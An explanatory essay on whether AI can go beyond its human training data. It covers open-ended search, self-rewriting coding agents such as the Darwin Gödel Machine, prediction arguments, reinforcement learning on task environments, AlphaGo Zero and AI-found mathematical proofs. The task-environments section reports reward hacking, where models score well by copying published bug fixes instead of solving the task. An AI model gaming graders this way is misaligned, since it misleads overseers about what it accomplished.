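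His example for environments is POET, a system he built with colleagues, which pairs simulated robots with obstacle courses. When a robot does well on its course, POET makes a slightly altered copy of it. If the new course is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots, POET keeps it and assigns the best of them to it. POET also moves robots between courses, and a robot from another course often did much better than one that had got stuck. But the courses only varied in features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so POET could not have produced a robot that swims or plays chess.

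Clune also didn't know what an environment generator should be rewarded for. This is a large gap in the proposal, because a system that can invent any task needs a way to identify which tasks are worth learning.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a criterion for this. They work at Google DeepMind, and they define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of outputs, or artifacts, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

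- **Novelty.** If the observer stops learning at t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. For every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the average over chance.
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict. For t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails the second, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows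 everything about flight.

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended because people accumulate knowledge through inventions that make further inventions possible, and a system that outperforms all of us would need to do the same. They don't think a model can learn to do this from a fixed dataset, because an observer who had fully learned the dataset would find nothing new in the model's output. In principle, a dataset could contain enough examples of discovery to teach the skill, but they think nobody could collect it efficiently in advance. People seldom record how ideas develop, and producing novelty requires continual adaptation to what has come before.

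The argument that a superhuman system must be open-ended supports only open-endedness within a time limit. A system could make centuries' worth of discoveries and then stop, and it would still be superhuman. The definition of open-endedness has a time-limited version that allows for this. Hughes and colleagues apply that version to AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world and whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

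Their case against language models also assumes that the data stays fixed. They accept that retraining on new data, or putting new material in a model's context, breaks this assumption. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts breaks it too.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, holders of this view have mostly worked on programs that improve themselves. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

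The system varies the code of a coding agent, including its prompts, tools and the steps it follows, but keeps the agent's language model frozen. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

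After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
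|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always start from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always start from the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping weaker agents clearly helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, as one would expect from the stepping-stone argument. But the system selected parents by their score on the same benchmark throughout. The result therefore shows that diversity helps in pursuing a fixed objective, not that fixed objectives fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let the tasks evolve too.

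The improvements were also techniques that human engineers already used. The agent learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed. When Zhang and colleagues switched the SWE-bench agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much of the gain carried over. It scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model. When they changed the Polyglot agent's model, it scored only about one percentage point higher than its original.

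Later systems change how the search chooses parents or what it may rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive all its descendants are, because an agent with a good score may have poor descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this productivity exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, they have to estimate it.

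The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable as well and tried the system on tasks other than coding. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer that people had built. The initial score was 0 only because the agent had answered in the wrong format.

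Another task was to write a reward function, which reinforcement learning then used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking, then were tested on writing rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The best solution is to jump, but it's easy to get stuck on standing tall. The new system almost always found jumping, while a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often did not. The difference between their median scores, 0.372 and 0.348, was not statistically significant over five runs. Without the archive, the new system scored only 0.116.

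The improvement procedure that evolved on these two tasks also helped produce better graders of olympiad mathematics, a task on which the original procedure typically made no progress in 50 rounds. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving. Zhang and colleagues caution that they kept the models, the tasks and the method of choosing parents fixed, and that they have not shown self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

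Investors have put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors. The company expects open-ended, self-improving AI to be the fastest route to superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) put the company's value at $4.65 billion in May, when it had fewer than 30 employees and no product. In July it signed a $410 million deal with Amazon for computing. The Japanese company Sakana AI, which took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine work, has set up its own laboratory for self-improving AI. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* argues that evolution produced human intelligence under tight limits on resources, and that AI could develop in a similar way without brute-force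 scaling.

### Diversity without evolution

The experiments give good reasons to keep a varied set of candidates and to let goals change, but much less reason to think that the search has to be evolutionary. Clune writes that "evolution is not required" for a system that learns how to learn, since policy gradients can serve the same purpose. Hughes and colleagues list evolutionary algorithms as one of four routes to open-endedness, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and automatic task generation. Their examples of open-ended systems include AlphaGo and AdA, which both learned through gradients. A developer can also use novelty as the reward in reinforcement learning.

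Evolution does have a practical advantage for improving programs, since code has no gradient to follow. But in the self-rewriting agents, changes come from a language model that reads the evidence rather than from random mutation, so the search depends on what that model learned from human text. Hughes and colleagues see this as a strength, because such a model already captures some of what people find interesting. That knowledge partly fills the gap that Clune left, and it makes open-ended search look more like an addition to pretraining than a replacement for it.

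The most direct comparison of evolution with gradient descent uses a network from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each image, and NEAT produced the variations. Users had no fixed target, so someone whose image of an egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and trained a second one by gradient descent to draw the same picture.

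The two pictures were nearly identical, but the networks worked very differently internally. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured and entangled, and suspect that large language models have it too, which would make it harder for them to build on what they have learned.

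The cause of the difference is unclear. The evolved network grew from a simple one through many changes of goal, with people choosing at each step, while the trained network started at full size with random weights and had only the finished skull as its target. Kumar and colleagues mainly blame the single fixed target and expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce the same disorder. It is also unclear how much the tidier structure helps with learning. Clune reports that networks from novelty search were more compact than those from ordinary search, but adapted no faster to new tasks in his own tests.

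A fairer test would train a network by gradient descent on each of the skull's ancestors in turn, so that the network went through the same changes of goal. Kumar and colleagues think a more open-ended form of gradient descent is possible, but say nobody has yet established one.

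## The view that prediction plus reinforcement is enough

The largest AI developers pretrain a model on text, then apply reinforcement learning to it. They expect this combination to keep producing new abilities without a more open-ended kind of gradient descent. Their approach is supported by a theoretical argument about what it takes to predict text and a practical one about how rewards can build on what the model has already learned from prediction.

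### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) rejects the idea that a model trained on human text cannot exceed human intelligence. He points out that writing a text is often easier than predicting it word by word.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model that processes text from left to right has to predict what follows 8051. If it can't factor and can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next, the best it can do is give each of the 21 two-digit primes a probability of 1/21, for a loss of ln 21, or about 3.04 (counting each number as one token). A model that can factor can narrow the next number to 83 or 97, and if the order is random its loss is ln 2, or about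 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards factoring, although the page's author never factored anything.

Ordinary text has the same property. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a hospital report about a patient with confusion and tremors. The model must predict the word that follows "were found to be" in a sentence about the patient's ammonia levels. The doctor only had to copy down a lab result, but the model has to guess it. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal", its loss is 1.61. If it had given "normal" 70%, its loss would have been 0.36. Training on each such error slightly strengthens whatever medical knowledge in the network favoured the right answer.

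Some evidence suggests that prediction does build this kind of machinery. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internals.

### What the argument leaves open

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the loss can keep falling after a model passes human ability, so the goal of predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. It doesn't show how far training will get. With 300-digit primes, a model that guessed blindly would have a loss of about 684 on each first factor, so learning to factor would greatly reduce the loss. But no publicly known method can factor such products on existing computers, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to learn to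 do it for large primes either. According to the book's supplement, nobody knows whether language models will learn enough to automate science.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in a comment on the post. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you play. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time is easy. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, added that human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. The important question is how a learner with limited resources approaches the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel between language models and people.

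Christiano also asked how models do their most useful thinking. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person reasoning step by step would write and get the outcome from that. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models got close enough to perfect prediction for the difference between the methods to stop mattering. Byrnes can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky proves about the loss and still maintain that, in practice, training produces models that copy human reasoning.

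One commenter, titotal, imagined a chess model trained on every game between humans and none involving computers. It would learn to play like a person and lose badly to a chess engine. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game transcripts named the winner first, a prompt saying that White wins could produce moves that fit a win. Titotal doubted that this could match an engine using the same amount of computation. In human games, White can win because Black blunders, so such a prompt wouldn't necessarily produce superhuman play.

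Patel's essay is a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic has a different objection. Compressing the training text well may well require understanding, but gradient descent does the compressing, and the model is the result. Einstein was intelligent because he came up with relativity, and learning relativity doesn't make someone else more intelligent. On this view, low loss shows that a model contains a lot of understanding, but not that it can produce more.

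By 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the question of pure prediction had little practical relevance because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

### Climbing from easy tasks to hard ones

Pretraining supplies the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. Patel's believer imagines a model that writes a correct 500-line code change once in 100 attempts. Rewarding the successes raises the rate to 10 in 100 and then to 90 in 100. The developer then moves on to 1,000-line changes, which the model now sometimes gets right.

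To see why the longer task becomes achievable, suppose a 1,000-line change consists of two 500-line changes that must both be right, and success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the other. If the model gets a 500-line change right with probability p, it gets the 1,000-line change right with probability p² and a 2,000-line change right with probability p⁴.

| Stage of training | 500 lines | 1,000 lines | 2,000 lines |
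|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Later | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Later still | 90% | 81% | 66% |

If the model makes 64 attempts at each task, a 1% success rate gives it a 47% chance of at least one success. At a 0.01% success rate the chance is 0.6%, so at the start the model learns much only from the 500-line tasks. By the time it gets those right 10% of the time, its success rate on the 1,000-line tasks has reached 1%, the same rate at which it started on the 500-line tasks. Starting with 2,000-line changes would have required about 100 million attempts for each success.

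This assumes that a long task differs from a short one only in length. If a large program needs a kind of design that small changes never require, practice on small changes may not help. But a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes could do better than the figures in the table. Patel's believer expects this, because models seem to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it.

The sceptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out latent ones. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. He wrote this before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

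### Task environments

Developers who want to do this need a large supply of tasks and a reliable way to grade them. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published an interview study on the subject with Epoch AI, a research institute. They heard from 18 people, half on calls and half in writing, who worked at startups that build training tasks, at newer AI companies and at the leading laboratories.

A task consists of a prompt and a grader, which is usually a program or another language model. The environment is whatever the model can act on. For a programming task, the environment might be a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs the tests to see whether the model has fixed the bug. Another environment is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and the interviewees saw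 rapid growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing reports and updating customer records.

Their main worry about quality was reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. A model asked to fix a bug might search for the published solution, or find the fix in a later version of the repository. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

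The interviewees also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality. Another founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is not. One researcher asked how to make sure contractors aren't just using language models. A laboratory researcher complained that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

Their advice on difficulty closely resembles the believer's plan. Several wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks the model always fails at first become learnable during training. The same person suggested dropping a task once its success rate reaches about 70%. Another wanted tasks that draw on common skills, so that progress on one helps with the next.

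Some of these people sell environments, so they have a reason to call environments a bottleneck. Their account of how training works in practice is still useful, because laboratories publish little about it.

Developers can produce some kinds of task automatically. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 code changes in public repositories. It keeps a change only if some tests fail without it and pass with it, and it doesn't break anything that worked before. This and other filters leave 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes. Another method, SWE-smith, puts new bugs into working code and keeps those that make a test fail. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

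This weakens Dwarkesh Patel's later claim that each skill takes hundreds of hired experts or more, at least for programming, where years of past work already come with tests. Most office work has no such archive, and Kourabi and Patel report that AI labs hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to design tasks in their fields.

### Where the recent gains came from

Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They credit 18 months of improvement entirely to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

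Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, point the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the pretraining loss of several models with a combined index of their abilities. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives these numbers for OpenAI's models:

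| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of text in this group, but it scored below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning completely, because reasoning models also spend more computation on each answer.

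Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared, which also fits this view.

Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but he doubts that it is. If the acceleration is real, the claim that reinforcement learning is the main source of progress is more accurate for 2024 and 2025 than for 2026.

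### Bringing out abilities or creating them

People who think current methods are enough disagree about what reinforcement learning does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a model's abilities come from pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, he describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of the pretrained model.

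Pachocki supports this by listing what OpenAI's models could do at each level of loss. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI then developed further in its reasoning models. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

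Reinforcement learning also expanded over this period, so we can't tell from the losses alone which stage of training was responsible for the mathematics. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss.

Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning "teaches models" to solve science problems and write code, which sounds more like creating abilities than bringing out latent ones. But his article is about whether pretraining loss would make a good limit on AI development, so his wording is weak evidence of his view on this question. Barber and Denain quote a clearer statement from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

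It can be hard to tell whether training brought out a latent ability or created a new one. In the coding example, training raises the model's success rate on a 2,000-line change from one in 100 million attempts to about two in three. Training only brought out the ability if any probability above zero counts as having it, but created it if the ability has to turn up in a feasible number of samples. Researchers try to settle this with pass@k experiments, which sample base models many times.

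The gains from reinforcement learning could last longer if it creates new abilities than if it mostly elicits ones the base model already had. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) asks whether they will run out soon in the second case. Once the latent abilities had become reliable, further progress would have to come from better pretraining, which is where Pachocki expects it. If reinforcement learning does create abilities, developers could keep improving models for as long as they can supply harder tasks and graders that the model can't fool.

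## Which training methods have produced behaviour absent from human data

The results from each kind of training signal so far give some indication of how long such progress can last. The clearest evidence comes from small models and game-playing systems that learned from one signal. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are far more impressive, but the models that produced them learned from several signals, so it is harder to tell which signal led to them.

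### Outplaying the players it copied

One of the commenters on Yudkowsky's post imagined a chess model trained on every human game. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of that experiment in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in text records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another on games between players up to 1,300, and a third on games between players up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish to establish its rating.

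The first two models reached about 1,500, so they played better than anyone they had copied. The third did no better than its teachers.

The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and close to 0 the model always plays the likeliest one. Suppose the players find the best move in some position 40% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over six bad moves, each bad move gets 10%. If most of them fall for the same trap, one bad move might get 50% and another 10%. The model's chance of playing the best move is then:

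| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Mostly the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote among the players. The good move wins when their mistakes are independent, because the mistakes split the vote, but when they share a mistake, the vote picks it more often than individual players would.

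Zhang and colleagues also proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player it copied if all the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. Under these conditions, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, which can't exceed the best player's.

In the games, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, a temperature near 0 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at an important moment.

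The third model probably failed because the players in its training data were too alike. In positions that came up often enough to compare, their moves varied less than those in the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 differs from one rated 2,000 by more than random errors. If so, voting can remove random errors but can't add understanding that none of the players has.

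The model's best moves were already its most likely ones. Many of the positions were absent from its training data, since almost every game is unique after the first 15 moves or so, but a decent club player would have found the moves. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and sometimes false knowledge of it, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. Voting worked well here too. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were independent.

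The second way is selection. If people mostly write about what they know, the data contains more good answers than a poll of everyone would, and the model can learn from the people who know each subject. This helps when non-experts share a misconception, as long as they don't write about it much.

The third is combination. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that place. If the model learns both facts in a form it can combine, it can identify who governs the person's birthplace, which neither expert could. So imitation can, in principle, produce things that are new to humanity, at least when different people already know the pieces.

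### Worked solutions without pretraining

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, asked how much a model could learn from worked solutions alone. They used Qwen-2.5 models in four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each size from three starting points: random weights, a short pretraining run on 10 billion tokens, and the full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train separate models on about 3.2 million mathematics solutions or 2.6 million programming solutions, processing roughly 100 billion tokens in all.

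The models with random weights had never seen any other text, but they learned to write coherent reasoning and solve hard competition problems. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of competitive programming problems. These are the shares of attempts that were correct:

| Model and test | No pretraining | Short pretraining | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
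| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 43% | 51% | 67% |
| 14 billion, average of four mathematics competitions | 29% | 42% | 45% |
| 14 billion, LiveCodeBench V5 | 51% | 54% | 60% |

With full pretraining but no fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored at most 9% on LiveCodeBench V5, even with lenient marking. Hassid and colleagues put the gap between no pretraining and full pretraining at 8 to 20 percentage points. The gap can be larger on a single test, such as the 24 points on AIME 2024 in the first row, but that test has only 30 problems.

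They conclude that fine-tuning at this scale mainly fits a model to the kind of problem developers will later test it on, and depends less on pretraining than people had assumed. In most cases, the short pretraining closed between 25% and 84% of the gap. They suspect it gave the network a better starting point and some basic language, since 10 billion tokens of general text contain little that helps with competition problems.

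They also found almost no transfer between subjects. Even with full pretraining, models fine-tuned on programming scored close to zero in mathematics, and vice versa. I would be cautious about reading this as a complete absence of shared ability. Before fine-tuning, the fully pretrained 14-billion-parameter model solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems under lenient marking. After fine-tuning on programming, it scored 0.1% on the same set, but this may be because it was answering in the wrong form.

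In this experiment, people posed the problems, but two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote the solutions. Their developers had trained both with reinforcement learning. The model that started from random weights even copied the way they stop to check an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how far a model could get by imitating human text. It does show that a network trained only on these solutions can learn, by imitation, a way of reasoning that reinforcement learning produced.

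The datasets' creators had removed problems that closely resembled the tests, so the test solutions were absent from the training data. People already knew the answers, because these were competition problems. Hassid and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning from random weights, and they point out that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

### Self-play

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it.

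A model that imitates people would therefore rarely play the move. If you sampled 10,000 moves from such a model, you would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, but you couldn't tell from the imitation alone that it was better than the other rare moves. AlphaGo could pick it out because it searched ahead and evaluated the resulting positions with a second network, which had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself. The move was also new to human experts in the sense that they would have rejected it.

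AlphaGo had nevertheless started by imitating people, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began in 2017 with random weights and only the rules. It learned like this:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations from the position. They favour moves with a high probability or good results so far, while still trying some of the others.
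3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it, and records each move's share of the visits, π.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Gradient descent moves p towards π and v towards z.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The second term is the same loss that imitation uses, except that the program's own search provides the demonstration. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and visits it 1,100 times out of 1,600. The network then trains towards 69%. The next search starts from a better network, so it can find better moves again.

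Self-play also solves the problem of getting a first success. In the three-answer puzzle at the start, the model learned nothing from nineteen attempts in twenty. By contrast, two copies of the same Go program are evenly matched however badly they play, so every game has a winner to learn from. The opponent improves along with the program, so the task never becomes too easy.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also trained a network to predict the moves in human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This is unusually direct evidence about the training signal, because both programs used the same kind of network. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human opening sequences, then dropped some of them in favour of variations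 that people had not used.

Search mattered during play as well as training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's preferred move without searching. The program therefore computed much of its superhuman behaviour during the game, rather than having it stored in the network's weights.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate training games, and only 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Training took about nine hours for chess and thirteen days for Go. A first-generation TPU can do at most about 92 trillion low-precision operations a second, so generating the games took at most about 1.5 × 10²² operations for chess and 5 × 10²³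 for Go. The chess limit is about a quarter of the compute for pretraining the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, and the Go limit is more than eight times that compute.

AlphaZero's play was new in all three senses, if we take the random network it started from as the base model. That network would almost never have produced strong chess, AlphaZero trained on no human data, and grandmasters studied its games for ideas. So a reward without human examples can produce new behaviour, and gradient descent is enough to learn it. But the games AlphaZero played have exact rules that a computer can simulate with little computation, and the result is always clear.

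### From games to proofs

Formal mathematics also has exact rules, but it has no opponent to keep the difficulty right, so someone has to supply the problems. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind translated about a million ordinary-language problems into roughly 80 million statements for the proof checker Lean. A network proposed steps, a tree search combined them, and Lean checked whether the result was a valid proof or disproof. Training on the successes made the network better at proposing steps.

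DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 human-written proof steps. Reinforcement learning took around 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean beforehand. For difficult problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on those it could prove, for up to three days. This shows that reinforcement learning can reach answers the system could not find at first, although the organisers already had solutions.

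A year later, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points, writing its proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker or other tools. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model that drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning. Sheryl Hsu, one of its developers, told Scientific American that the team had increased its thinking time from minutes to hours and that the gains surprised them. We don't know whether a proof checker was used to train it.

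### Open problems in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solution. It disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with about 1% more pairs per point each time n doubles, so the number grows roughly as n^1.014. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

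The proof used methods from algebraic number theory that had been standard for decades. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explains that nobody had found it because a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving his construction into more general number systems, and know a specialised theory well enough to do it. The mathematician Will Sawin explained that the obvious approach, taking ever larger pieces of one number system, only reproduces Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems.

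This looks a lot like the combination that Abreu and colleagues describe, in which one system draws on knowledge from two fields. Kevin Buzzard, in Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős*, said that the basic ideas were already in the literature but that combining them took real ingenuity. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews argued that the proof introduced no new technique. The theorem was new to humanity, but Byrnes could accept this result without changing his mind, because he thinks imitation can produce new arrangements of familiar concepts.

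The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case for him. It concerns large systems of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. The arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. The conjecture says that even if 99% of the equations can hold at once, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October.

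A proof of this kind has to turn a problem already known to be hard into a system of equations. It uses an error-correcting code, which spreads a possible solution over many values so that checking a few reveals whether the whole is consistent. Earlier attempts used two standard codes and did not succeed, but the AI proof uses a different one. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On first reading, she called the code "completely new" and compared it to the work of aliens.

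Moshkovitz then studied the proof for several weeks with other experts. In a lecture announcement (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*), she describes the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". Hadamard is one of the two standard codes, so the new code is related to known ones, although Moshkovitz still considers it the main new idea. Her three-hour lecture did not reach the last part of the argument.

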